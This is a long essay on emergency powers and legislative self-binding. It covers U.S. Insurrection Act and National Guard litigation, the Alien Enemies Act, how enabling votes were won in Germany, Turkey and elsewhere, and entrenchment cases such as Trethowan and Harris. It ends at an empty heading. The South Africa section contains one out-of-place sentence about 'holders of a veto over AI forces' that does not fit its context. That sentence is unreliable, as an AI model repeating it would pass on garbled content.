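The Insurrection Act dates from the early years of the United States, and Congress greatly expanded it during the Civil War and Reconstruction. It lets the president send soldiers to put down a rebellion or enforce federal law, in some cases against a state's wishes. The president doesn't need a vote of Congress, and the act sets no time limit. Nunn's *The Most Dangerous Law in America* describes the president's discretion under the act as virtually limitless.

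*Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai, 2026), however, argues that the act is narrower than it looks because its drafting history places substantial limits on the president. That history can limit the president only if judges are willing to consider it, and in 1827 the Supreme Court held, in a case about an earlier militia law, that the president alone decides whether the emergency exists. *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* (Braver, 2026) argues that any court asked to defer to the president in this way must first examine how Congress wrote the law.

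### The National Guard cases

In 2025 Trump used a less familiar law, Section 12406 of the military code. It lets the president take command of the National Guard, whose mostly part-time soldiers normally serve under their state's governor. He can do so if there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of one, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Richard Nixon had used an earlier version in 1970 to move the mail during a postal strike.

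In June 2025 President Trump took command of National Guard members in California after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. No president had done this without a governor's permission since 1965, according to *Court Upholds President's Control of California Guard*, an article from the National Guard Association of the United States. A federal judge ruled within days that Trump had acted illegally. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Trump keep control while the case continued and held that the law gives governors no veto.

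The Supreme Court took a stricter view that December, ruling 6 to 3 in a case about Chicago that Trump had probably lacked authority to take command of the Guard there. SCOTUSblog's *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* explains that the Court read "regular forces" to mean the regular military. A president must therefore have legal authority to use the army to enforce the law, and must show that even the army would not be enough. Trump withdrew the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but wrote that it would come back, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form".

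In its full ruling on 23 October 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the Los Angeles order was probably illegal, that courts can review such orders, and that presidents deserve only limited deference. The panel rejected the claim of a rebellion as outside the "range of honest judgment", according to *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), a statement from the governor's office. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, notes that the decision had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months before.

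Delay has helped the government more in Washington, D.C., where the National Guard answers to the president rather than a governor. More than 2,000 troops had deployed there since August 2025, and in December 2025 an appeals court let them stay while it considered the case. In October 2026 the court was still hearing arguments about whether the deployment was legal, according to Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026).

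### The Alien Enemies Act

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which is older than any of these laws, lets the president detain and remove citizens of an enemy country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". The government used it in the Second World War against German, Italian and Japanese nationals. On 14 March 2025 Trump invoked it against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, on the theory that drug trafficking by such gangs amounted to an incursion by Venezuela. The government deported hundreds of people under the act, some to a prison in El Salvador.

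Vladeck's *The End of the Alien Enemies* follows the court cases. On 15 March a judge ordered the government to stop the removals, but it refused to turn back planes already in the air. In April the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that detainees had to bring their challenges where the government was holding them. It also ruled that the government had to give them notice and time to do so. Twelve days later, just before one in the morning, the Court blocked the removal of a group in northern Texas. It never decided whether Trump's proclamation was lawful.

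In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, found that there had been no war, invasion or predatory incursion. Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, arguing that the majority was second-guessing the president on foreign affairs, against more than 200 years of precedent. The full court set the panel's ruling aside four weeks later. In August 2026 it dismissed the appeal because the government had removed the three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law.

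Vladeck counts the litigation as a practical success, since the government has removed nobody under the Alien Enemies Act since 15 March 2025. But no binding ruling stops this president or a later one from trying to use the act again. Moore (2026) reports in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* that the Justice Department also asked to drop its appeal in the Los Angeles case, but the Ninth Circuit refused. As a result, a precedent now limits the Guard statute. A government that loses in the lower courts can often avoid such a precedent by ending the dispute before a higher court rules.

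### Automatic expiry and the case against it

Most proposals for reform would make an emergency end unless Congress votes to continue it. The Brennan Center's *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (Weiser 2026) would let an emergency last 30 days, after which Congress could extend it one year at a time. In 2022, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, suggested an initial limit of 20 days. Committees in both chambers approved similar bills by wide margins in 2024, but none became law.

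Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, also favoured a 30-day limit in an article for Reason (2025), but he now wants a shorter one. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin 2026), published that November, he argues that presidents have tried to turn powers meant for unexpected crises into blank checks. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), he would let a declaration last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, and then require a new law. Because the National Emergencies Act doesn't govern troops at home, he also proposes separate changes to the Insurrection Act and the Guard statute. In a chapter with Joshua Braver, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), he argues that legislation will work only if courts also stop deferring to the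 president.

In the Chicago case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted against Trump on narrower grounds than the majority and raised the main practical worry about tighter limits. He wrote that, under the majority's reading, the president could not call up the Guard if a mob attacked a federal courthouse and no regular troops were ready. The Washington Times (2025) also reports his concern that the ruling could lead presidents to use active-duty soldiers instead. Automatic expiry avoids the courthouse problem because it lets the president act at once and limits only how long he can continue. But the concern about active-duty soldiers is a good reason to change the Guard statute and the Insurrection Act together, since a president who can't use one may turn to the other.

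Automatic expiry also carries a risk. If an attack or a deadlock kept Congress from voting, a president could lose powers he needed, and a ten-day limit would leave little time to recover. Austria's experience suggests the opposite rule is worse. Dollfuss's decrees stayed in force while parliament could not meet, which gave him a reason to keep it from meeting. With automatic expiry, a president who wanted to keep his emergency powers would need Congress to be able to vote.

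Routine renewal could weaken the reform more than deadlock would. If Congress had to renew all 51 current emergencies every year, it would face about one vote a week, many of them on sanctions that few members oppose. It would probably renew them in batches, and a dangerous emergency could be renewed with the rest. Congress could reduce this risk by moving long-standing sanctions into ordinary law and keeping separate votes for emergencies that involve troops, detention or control of communications.

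## How enabling votes are won by force, exclusion and fear of standing alone

Automatic expiry depends on members feeling able to vote no, and in several of the cases so far they had good reason to think they could not. The table compares seven votes.

| Vote | Members missing | Pressure | Limits promised | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, electoral law, July 1923: 223–123 | Nearly 200 absent | Armed squads in the galleries | A third of the seats for other lists | A second government list took some; the Chamber expelled 123 deputies in 1926 |
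| Germany, March 1933: 444–94 | 109, including all 81 Communists | Arrests, armed men at the session, private promises | Four years; Reichstag, Reichsrat and President protected | Reichsrat and separate presidency gone by August 1934; term extended three times |
| France, July 1940: 569–80 | 178 of 847 | Defeat, talk of a coup and labour camps | The nation would ratify the constitution | No ratification |
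| United States, September 2001: 420–1 and 98–0 | None excluded | Attacks three days earlier | A link to those attacks | Presidents stretched the link; still in force |
| Venezuela, November 2013: 99 votes, the minimum | One opponent, replaced by her substitute | Loss of immunity | One year | Expired; a new grant followed in 2015 |
| Turkey, July 2016: 346–115 | No deputies yet in jail | A coup attempt six days earlier | Ninety days; only matters the emergency required | Seven extensions; many changes became permanent |
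| Hungary, March 2020: 137–53 | None excluded | An epidemic; a loyal majority | Parliament could withdraw the power | Ended in June 2020; renewable emergencies followed |

### The methods

Governments have usually combined several methods. Arresting opponents keeps them from voting, but they normally still count as members. Cancelling their seats can also lower the number of votes or members present that a measure needs, as it did in Austria in 1934. Changing the rules of procedure can have a similar effect. According to a Nuremberg trial transcript on the website PHDN, Frick told the German cabinet that if absentees counted as present, the Enabling Act could probably pass all three readings in one day.

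Threats at the session affect everyone who attends, including members the government has no plans to arrest. In March 1933, crowds outside the Kroll Opera House chanted that there would be trouble unless the Enabling Act passed. Promises give frightened members a reason for voting yes that they can repeat to voters. Haste leaves opponents little time to find one another, as it did in France in 1940.

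### How Turkey's parliament exposed its opposition

A parliament can also expose its own members to arrest and trial. In the spring of 2016, before the coup attempt, Turkey's parliament suspended part of the constitutional rule that nobody could detain, question or try a deputy without its consent. The suspension applied only to cases already pending. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Suspension of the Second Paragraph of Article 83* (2016) counts about 800 files against 139 of the 550 deputies. Those 139 included 51 of the 59 deputies of the HDP, a left-wing party with mainly Kurdish support, but only 27 of the governing AKP's 317. Most of the files concerned speech, such as insulting the president or spreading terrorist propaganda.

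Under the ordinary procedure, committees examined each request to lift a deputy's immunity before the full chamber voted. Deputies could defend themselves at every stage and then appeal to the Constitutional Court. The suspension removed all these protections for the 139 deputies it covered. Its drafters argued that handling so many requests one by one would take up much of the parliamentary term. The Venice Commission answered that parliament could have simplified its rules, and could at least have kept the appeal. The AKP said that parliament would not act on new requests until the deputies' terms ended, so a deputy accused a month later would in practice be safe.

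The AKP had too few seats to amend the constitution alone. The CHP, the main opposition party, thought the amendment unconstitutional and had 51 deputies on the list, but it voted in favour to avoid being accused of protecting people who supported terrorism.

Some deputies then asked the Constitutional Court to treat the amendment as a set of individual decisions, which it could review. The court refused because the text had the form of a constitutional amendment. One-fifth of parliament, or 110 deputies, could have requested a narrower review of the majorities and the procedure. The CHP had 133 deputies but did not request this review.

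The Venice Commission called the suspension a misuse of the amendment procedure. None of the 139 had been arrested by mid-October 2016, though the HDP expected arrests soon. By January 2017 several opposition deputies were in jail. The suspension probably also affected deputies who were still free, since prosecutors could now choose when to act against them.

### Three explanations that fall short

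The CHP voted as it did without having to be forced. Ermakoff developed his theory to explain cases in which a group helps bring about its own defeat. His essay *Abdication and political collapse*, in Politika, summarizes the theory and tests the usual explanations mainly against the case of Germany's Catholic Centre Party.

Coercion, the most obvious explanation, does not seem to fully account for the Centre's yes vote. The Social Democrats were in greater danger, and all 94 who attended voted no. One of them, Wilhelm Hoegner, recalled in memoirs reprinted by Morsey that friends in the Centre had warned that the Nazis were planning a massacre and that the Social Democrats would be lucky if half of them survived. One member proposed staying away, and the women in the group argued passionately against it. In 1949 Paul Löbe told the new West German parliament that 24 of the 94 had died for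 their resistance.

Ermakoff concludes that threats alone don't make members submit. The effect of a threat depends on how members interpret it and on whether they think their colleagues see things the same way. This shows that fear alone was not enough to decide the vote, but the Centre might still have voted no without it.

The second explanation is that members misjudged Hitler, but Ermakoff thinks those who later pleaded ignorance had mostly adjusted their beliefs to fit their vote. The Politika essay quotes the Centre politician Eugen Bolz warning in a February 1933 speech that the Nazis believed the state could do anything. In early March, a confidential party memo discussed what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy.

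He is probably right about Hitler's aims, but members could understand those aims and still misjudge how long Hitler would last. Wilhelm Simpfendörfer, from a small Protestant party that also voted yes, testified in 1947 that his group had thought the Nazis lacked able people and had counted on the army. His colleague Paul Bausch had expected governing to wear the movement out. Such testimony is partly self-serving, but Italian Liberals had made a similar mistake about Mussolini ten years earlier.

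The third explanation, sympathy with Nazi ideas, fits badly with how Centre members behaved. Former chancellor Heinrich Brüning told them the act was the most monstrous demand anyone had ever made of a parliament. Others wept, hesitated until the last hours or regretted their vote afterwards.

### The Centre Party decides

The minutes and recollections in Morsey record the Centre Party's decision in detail. Its chairman, the priest Ludwig Kaas, met Hitler on 22 March. He asked that the President keep a role in lawmaking, that a committee examine the new laws, and that the act exclude some subjects. Hitler gave assurances about the churches, schools, judges and states. He also said that if the act failed, he would carry out the same measures by declaring a state emergency.

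Kaas reported to the members late the next morning. He warned that if they refused, the party would face unpleasant consequences and the government would get its way by other means. He declined to recommend how to vote. Brüning said he could hardly vote yes.

That afternoon, after Hitler's speech, the members held a trial vote. A note by one of them, Ernst Föhr, records 57 in favour, 9 against and 5 abstentions, but later recollections put the number of opponents as high as 15. Jakob Kaiser, who voted no, remembered that members had to write their names on their slips, though only two tellers were supposed to see the slips.

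Clara Siebert, another member, described the discussion in 1945. Kaas told the group that the responsibility was too heavy for anyone to bear alone, so the vote had to be "depersonalized", which only unanimity could achieve. Joseph Wirth, also a former chancellor, left the room in tears, and Siebert fetched him back. The trade unionist Joseph Ersing consulted union leaders in the building and came back with their request for a yes vote. Wirth said that if the workers could make this sacrifice, so could he. Brüning said only that he would be at the opera house. Siebert had been inclined to vote no, but she took Brüning's decision as her own.

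All 72 Centre members present voted yes. Kaas even tried to persuade a Social Democrat, Heinrich Ritzel, to vote yes by reminding him that he had a wife and three children. Ritzel answered that Kaas had neither and begged him to vote no.

### How members fall into line

By Ermakoff's account, a few members in such a group will act on their own convictions whatever the others do. Most want to avoid standing alone, so they look for a position that everyone will share. They can find it in three ways:

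- They follow colleagues who have already committed themselves, as Wirth and Siebert did.
- They sound one another out in private and form an idea of what the group will do. The trial vote did this more formally.
- They infer from a public event how everyone else will react. The news that President Hindenburg had accepted the act may have worked in this way.

The same thing can happen between parties. Hans Ritter von Lex, of the Bavarian People's Party, recalled in 1946 that his group heard on the evening of 22 March that the Centre had decided to vote yes, and at nine the next morning that Brüning and Wirth would too. If he remembered the times correctly, his party was following a decision that the Centre had not yet made, since Brüning was still objecting two hours later.

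The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled the first of these processes mathematically in 1978. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person does. Suppose ten members have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The member with threshold 0 gives way first, which leads the member with threshold 1 to give way, then the member with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have done so.

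Now suppose that the member with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first member gives way as before, but one person giving way is not enough to move anyone else, so the other nine hold out. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so two almost equally courageous groups can vote in opposite ways. A unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence of what the members believed.

A false report can also restart the process. If the members of the second group hear that two colleagues have given in when only one has, both members with threshold 2 will follow, and then everyone else will too.

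### Which way a group turns

*Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* names the main objection to the alignment explanation in its title. Alignment explains why members vote alike, but it could just as well lead them all to vote no. The Social Democrats also acted together, and they voted against the Enabling Act.

Ermakoff writes in the Politika essay that a group under threat can split, give way or resist, and that a good theory has to explain both surrender and resistance. His example is the night of 4 August 1789, when nobles and clergy in the French National Assembly renounced their feudal rights. Speeches against feudal abuses had angered the nobles, and the sitting could have ended in a quarrel. While they were hesitating, the duc de Châtelet announced he was giving up his own rights, and others rushed to do the same. On this account, what a group does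 depends on who makes a public commitment while the rest are undecided.

This answer is only partial, because it doesn't predict who will speak first or what that person will say, which depends on other causes. Threats make it more dangerous to lead a refusal than a surrender. Loyalties matter too. One Social Democrat recalled that nobody in his group had argued for a yes vote, and in France members of pro-democratic political families were more likely to vote no. Party leaders can also settle which way a group votes by insisting on unity. Once Kaas wanted a single position from a group that had split 57 to 9, it was almost certain to be yes.

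Of the votes in the table, the theory also explains the CHP's vote of 2016 better than the Hungarian act of 2020, for which party discipline is a simpler explanation. The CHP feared the accusation it would face if it refused.

### What voting rules could change

A secret ballot protects members from reprisals and makes it harder for them to copy one another in the chamber. But it also hides their votes from the people who elected them, which seems to have helped Italy's electoral law pass in 1923. An open roll call lets hesitant members see that others are refusing, which might keep them from giving in. But it also exposes those who refuse, and members who vote late can follow those who voted early. A chamber could instead have everyone vote at once and publish how each member voted afterwards. Members would remain accountable, but they could still agree on a position beforehand, as the Centre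 did.

Counting all members, instead of only those present, would have made a larger difference in Germany. It would have raised the votes needed from 359 to 432, and the act received 444. If the nine opponents and five abstainers in the Centre's trial vote had withheld their support, the act would have had 430 votes and failed. Under the actual rule their votes could not change the result, so refusing carried a risk and no practical gain. Counting all members also lets a frightened member oppose a measure by staying at home, which takes less courage than voting no in front of armed men.

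Such a rule has to count every seat filled at the last election, or a government can lower the requirement by cancelling seats. Even a rule that counted every seat would not have changed the result in France in 1940 or Venezuela in 2013.

A minimum delay would give members time to check what they had been told. The Centre voted while waiting for a letter in which Hitler was to confirm his promises. In his memoirs, Brüning says Kaas asked about it twice during the sitting and was told each time that it was on its way. The letter never came, and postponing the vote by even a day might have made members suspicious. Requiring a second vote two weeks later, before the act took effect, would also have delayed the cabinet's move against the states, but it would have given the SA two more weeks to frighten members. Delay therefore helps most against haste and false promises, and much less against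 a government whose supporters are already armed.

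## Whether a legislature can bind itself against abolishing its own powers

Requiring the votes of a set share of all members, or a second vote, gives little protection if the same majority can first repeal the requirement. In October 2019 the British government asked the House of Commons for an early election. Under a 2011 act it needed the votes of two-thirds of all 650 seats, or 434, and it got 299. The next day the Commons passed a short bill setting an election date. The bill needed only a simple majority because the two-thirds rule was in an ordinary statute, which a later statute could override.

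Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Whether a legislature can bind itself this way is an old puzzle. If it can make any law, it should be able to make one that limits its future laws, but once that law takes effect, there is a law it can't make.

### Two meanings of unlimited power

The jurist A. V. Dicey gave the classic British answer in his *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). Dicey argued that Parliament can make or unmake any law, and that no court may set its laws aside. No Parliament can therefore bind the next one on any subject, because a later act overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it. But he thought a sovereign body could give up all its power, either by dissolving itself and leaving nobody able to summon a successor, or by transferring its authority to someone else.

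Whether a legislature can bind itself depends, according to H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), on which of two kinds of unlimited power it has. Hart compared the question to whether God can limit himself. A legislature with continuing omnipotence can make any law at any time, so it can never make one that it couldn't later repeal. If its omnipotence is instead self-embracing, it can limit itself, but it is no longer omnipotent once it does. Hart thought that the kind a legislature has depends on the rule its courts and officials accept, not on logic, and in Britain they had long accepted the continuing kind.

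Neither continuing nor self-embracing omnipotence protects a legislature well against enabling acts. Under continuing omnipotence, the legislature can always repeal such an act, but this helps little once the government decides who sits in the chamber, as it did in Germany from November 1933. A legislature with self-embracing omnipotence can forbid itself to pass an enabling act, but it can also pass one that can never be repealed. A legislature needs to be able to block the surrender of its authority but unable to make a surrender permanent.

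### A clause that protects itself

Many lawyers have looked for a legislature's power to bind itself in rules about procedure. A manner-and-form rule leaves a legislature free to pass any law but prescribes how it must pass certain ones, for example with a referendum or a special majority. Defenders say this redefines the legislature instead of limiting it. Where a referendum is required, they argue, the lawmaker for that subject becomes the two chambers together with the voters.

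The leading case comes from the Australian state of New South Wales, which had an elected Assembly and an appointed upper house, the Legislative Council. In 1929 its parliament added section 7A to the state constitution. Under this section, a bill to abolish the Council or change its powers could not go to the governor for assent until voters approved it in a referendum held at least two months after both chambers passed it. Subsection 6 applied the same condition to any bill to repeal or amend section 7A itself.

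Late in 1930 the Labor government of Jack Lang put two bills through both chambers. One would repeal section 7A and the other would abolish the Council. According to a history by the law firm Allens, the Council passed them believing that a referendum would still follow, but Lang announced that he would skip it. Arthur Trethowan and other members of the Council sued, and the state's Supreme Court barred ministers from presenting the bills for assent. The High Court of Australia (1931) upheld that order by three judges to two. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the British dominions, agreed in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932).

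Without subsection 6, Lang could have repealed section 7A by an ordinary majority and then abolished the Council. The New South Wales legislature had done something similar in 1857, when it repealed an unprotected requirement in the 1855 constitution for special majorities to change the upper house. Hungary's parliament repealed its four-fifths rule in much the same way in 2010. Subsection 6 is part of the section it protects, so there is no need for an endless series of clauses, each protecting the one before.

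The Privy Council relied on the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, a British statute that let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions, but only in the manner and form that existing law required. The New South Wales parliament therefore needed a higher law to make its rule binding. Justice Rich of the High Court of Australia gave a second reason, that section 7A had made the voters part of the legislature for this purpose. His argument would work even without a British statute.

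The Australia Act 1986 now gives Australian states a similar higher law. In 2003 the High Court enforced a Western Australian rule that bills changing the state's electoral districts need an absolute majority (more than half of all members) in each chamber. Johnston (2017), in *Attorney General (WA) v Marquet*, writes that the decision reversed a 25-year trend in which such rules had not seriously restrained the state's parliament.

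A *Case Comment* in the McGill Law Journal notes that a simple majority in each chamber was enough to abolish Queensland's upper house, the Legislative Council. Queensland voters had rejected abolition in a 1917 referendum, but the government appointed new members who favoured it, and in 1921 the Council voted to abolish itself. In New South Wales, voters rejected the abolition of their own Council in a 1961 referendum.

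### British judges on a two-step evasion

No statute ranks above the British Parliament. In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered what that means for rules about procedure. The Parliament Act 1911 lets the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay, and a 1949 act, itself passed this way, shortened the delay. Opponents of a ban on hunting with dogs argued that the 1949 act was invalid and that the ban was therefore invalid too. All nine judges held that both were valid.

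Several judges also discussed whether the Commons could, hypothetically, postpone an election by using the 1911 act twice. The act excludes bills that would extend the life of Parliament beyond five years, but it doesn't expressly forbid using the act to delete that exclusion. The Commons might then use the act again to extend Parliament's life. Lord Bingham thought this would be lawful. According to a House of Lords Library summary, Lord Nicholls reasoned that the ban on doing this in one step implies a ban on doing it in two, since otherwise the ban would be easy to evade. Lords Hope and Carswell agreed with him.

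Lord Steyn went further, saying that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both chambers for a specific purpose and that nobody could then disregard that requirement. He also suggested that courts might refuse to apply an act that abolished judicial review. Lady Hale reasoned that if Parliament can make legislating easier, as it did in 1911, it can perhaps also make it harder.

*Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, by Ekins, argues that the British Parliament cannot bind its successors to a procedure for changing the law. Ekins accepts that manner-and-form rules, which prescribe how laws must be passed, bind legislatures created by statute, such as those of former colonies. But no statute gave the British Parliament its authority, so he argues that a later Parliament can change the law by making its intention clear, whatever procedure an earlier one laid down. A section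 that Parliament added to the Scotland Act in 2016 declares the Scottish Parliament permanent unless Scottish voters agree in a referendum to abolish it. By the same reasoning, Ekins considers this a political commitment, so abolition without a referendum would be unconstitutional but lawful.

The judges' remarks were not needed to decide the case, and no British court has struck down an act because Parliament ignored a procedure set by an earlier one. A British safeguard of this kind would therefore rest on an argument that the courts might well reject.

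### How South Africa's government made a two-thirds majority

South Africa's constitution of 1910 was an act of the British Parliament. It entrenched the equality of the two official languages and a voting system in the Cape Province that depended on property and literacy instead of race. Changing either required the agreement of two-thirds of all members of both chambers of the South African parliament, sitting together. The clause that set this requirement also applied it to changing the clause itself. In 1936 the South African parliament removed black voters from the Cape's common roll by the required majority.

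The National Party took power in 1948 and wanted to remove the remaining non-white voters from the roll, about 40,000 people of mixed descent whom the law called Coloured. It lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to do so. In 1951 it passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by simple majorities in separate sittings, arguing that a sovereign parliament could not be bound by its predecessors. On 20 March 1952 the Appellate Division, the highest court, unanimously held the act invalid, according to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*.

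Chief Justice Centlivres explained, in a passage quoted in a summary of *Minister of the Interior v Harris*, that a state can be sovereign without having a completely sovereign legislature. South Africa could divide its lawmaking power between parliament in its ordinary form and parliament in a joint sitting. This resembles Justice Rich's view that the law can define a different legislature for different subjects.

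Prime Minister D. F. Malan announced the same day that he would not accept the ruling. His government then passed an act that turned parliament into a "High Court of Parliament", which could overrule the Appellate Division by a simple majority. The judges struck down this act too, because the new body was parliament under another name. The German law journal note *Der Verfassungsstreit in der Südafrikanischen Union um das Wahlgesetz von 1951* (1953) dates the second ruling to 13 November 1952, while liberalism.co.za puts it two weeks earlier.

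Malan then sought opposition votes. *The Senate Farce*, a 1959 article by the political journalist Uys, lists three failed bills. One lapsed because it lacked a two-thirds majority, Malan withdrew another that would have split the court in two, and a joint sitting defeated the third in 1954. The entrenched clause therefore survived more than three years of government attempts to get around it.

His successor, J. G. Strijdom, changed the bodies that applied the clause. The constitution did not entrench the size of the Senate or the number of judges, so an ordinary majority could change both. In 1955 parliament raised the number of judges who heard constitutional cases from five to eleven and enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89. The effect on a joint sitting can be calculated from the figures in Papers Past's *Upper House in Africa* (1955), a press report. It gives the opposition 85 seats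 in the Assembly, but its other figures are consistent only with 65.

| | Old Senate | New Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Assembly | 159 | 159 |
| Members of the Senate | 48 | 89 |
| Votes needed for two-thirds | 138 of 207 | 166 of 248 |
| Government votes | 94 + 30 = 124 | 94 + 77 = 171 |
| Result | 14 short | 5 to spare |

Adding seats is an inefficient way to reach a two-thirds majority, because each new member raises the threshold by two-thirds of a vote. To make up a shortfall of 14 votes, the government needed 42 more loyal senators. It added 41 seats, which would have left it with 165 votes, one too few, even if its supporters had filled them all. It therefore also needed some of the opposition's existing seats. As Uys explains, the Senate Act replaced proportional representation with a system in which the largest party in a province took all that province's seats. The opposition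 fell from 18 senators to 12.

The government seems to have had little interest in the Senate as a check. In June 1955 the interior minister proposed letting bills become law even if the Senate rejected them, according to Papers Past's *South African Senate Bill*. He was answering opposition fears that the National Party would control the Senate for years, even if it lost an election.

Early in 1956 the joint sitting passed an act, by the required two-thirds majority, that removed Coloured voters from the common roll and barred courts from reviewing most future statutes. Two voters challenged this act and the Senate Act in *Collins*. Horrell reports in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa* that the court in Cape Town ruled against them unanimously, and the Appellate Division did so by ten judges to one. The Chief Justice reasoned that each step was lawful by itself, because the Senate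 Act did not change anyone's voting rights and the later act had the majority the constitution required.

Oliver Schreiner, the only dissenter, considered the two steps together and held that a Senate set up solely to supply a two-thirds majority for one vote was not a "House of Parliament" in the sense the constitution intended. Lord Nicholls took a similar approach to a two-step evasion almost fifty years later. Schreiner's argument is attractive, but it requires judges to decide why a legislature reformed itself. Many upper houses have changed size for mixed reasons, though in this case the purpose was hardly in dispute.

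Enlarging the Senate certainly affected the result, but enlarging the court may not have, since Centlivres, who wrote the unanimous 1952 judgment against the government, was still Chief Justice. The previous section's rule of counting every member would not have helped, because South Africa's clause already counted them all. A government can defeat such a rule by adding seats as well as by cancelling them, so a legislature has to entrench the number of voters and how they get their seats along with the threshold. The same would apply to the holders of a veto over AI forces.

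Until December 2024, an ordinary law fixed the number and terms of judges on Germany's Constitutional Court, so a simple majority could change them. Parliament then wrote both into the constitution, and changing them now takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

### The American debate over entrenched statutes

American lawyers generally hold that one Congress can't bind another by statute. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 tested this in a minor matter. It created a board to hold down government spending on health care and let Congress abolish the board only in 2017, by a resolution that three-fifths of the members of each chamber supported. Congress instead abolished the board in an ordinary budget bill in February 2018. The repeal stood, although only 240 representatives had voted for the bill, 21 fewer than three-fifths of the House.

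Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule attacked the traditional rule against entrenchment in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002). They argued that nothing in the constitution's text forbids a legislature from entrenching a statute, and that legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay, signing long contracts and building things that are hard to undo. They saw an entrenched statute as another such tool, which a legislature could use well or badly.

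John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that the constitution lets a simple majority pass most laws and lists the exceptions, so a statute that adds an exception in effect amends the constitution without following the amendment procedure. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport objected the same year that if 51 senators could pass a law that took 67 to repeal, a party could lock in its program on its last day in power. They argued that repeal should require a supermajority only for rules that a supermajority passed.

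Borrowing also differs from entrenchment because a debt makes later choices more expensive, while an entrenched statute makes some of them invalid. Posner and Vermeule are right that the difference can be small in practice, but a legislature can still end a bad contract by paying compensation.

Congress can grant war powers by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to recover them. Under the traditional rule against entrenchment, it can't correct this with an ordinary statute that makes such grants harder to pass, since any later majority could ignore the requirement. The rule therefore leaves in place a strong form of entrenchment that favours the executive. This asymmetry is hard to defend by McGinnis and Rappaport's standard, although it comes from the constitution rather than a statute.

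### Amending the amendment rule

A legislature might use a constitution's amendment procedure to change that procedure. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this creates a logical problem. Suppose a constitution requires a two-thirds vote for amendments, and two-thirds of the members vote to let a simple majority pass future ones. The new rule gets its validity from the old one but contradicts it, and a sound deduction can't have a conclusion that contradicts its premise.

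Ross's solution was to posit an unwritten norm behind the constitution. Citizens and officials must obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until it appoints a successor, then obey each successor until it appoints another. The new rule then rests on this norm instead of on the rule it replaces. Hart had suggested a simpler solution, reading the old rule as applying only until someone validly changes it. The two rules then govern different times and don't conflict.

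Section 21 of the philosopher Peter Suber's book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) treats self-amendment as a special case of the paradox of omnipotence. According to Suber, people who apply formal logic to law call self-limitation contradictory, but nobody applying strictly legal criteria has ever done so. He concludes that legal change doesn't have to work like a deduction, and that a new amendment rule becomes law because officials and the public accept it.

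Governments have changed their own amendment rules. El Salvador's constitution used to require one legislature to approve an amendment and the next one, after an election, to ratify it. In January 2025 the legislature completed an amendment that lets three-quarters of its members do both in one term. In July it used the new procedure to abolish presidential term limits in a single day. If Ross's puzzle made self-amendment impossible, every amendment rule would automatically be permanent. In practice, a legislature that wants its rule to last has to say so and find someone to enforce it.

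### Eternity clauses and the basic structure

West Germany adopted the best-known eternity clause in 1949, with the Enabling Act in mind. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, prohibits amendments that affect the division of the country into states, their participation in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic federal state in which separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies exercise power. Article 79(3) would therefore prohibit an amendment that let the cabinet make laws as it pleased, even if every member of parliament voted for it.

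Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the things it protects. Most German lawyers think parliament can't repeal it anyway, for much the same reason Lord Nicholls gave. In Portugal, by contrast, parliament did amend the list of unamendable principles. The 1976 constitution had included collective ownership of the main means of production on that list, and parliament removed it in 1989.

India's constitution has no eternity clause, but its Supreme Court created a similar limit in *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973). It held, by seven judges to six, that parliament could amend any article but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The majority reasoned that a change counts as an amendment only if the thing amended survives. Carl Schmitt had taken a similar view in 1928, as did Julien Laferrière in his argument against the French act of 1940.

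Indira Gandhi's government tested the Indian doctrine during the emergency it obtained in 1975. In November that year, the court struck down the main part of an amendment that shielded her election from review. The next year parliament passed another amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits and that courts could not review amendments. The court struck down those provisions in 1980, holding that parliament could not use its limited amending power to make that power unlimited. The ruling stops parliament from removing the limit by amendment, much as subsection 6 protected the rule in New South Wales, although in India the protection came from judges instead of a text.

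### A ban on repeal and a ban on delegation

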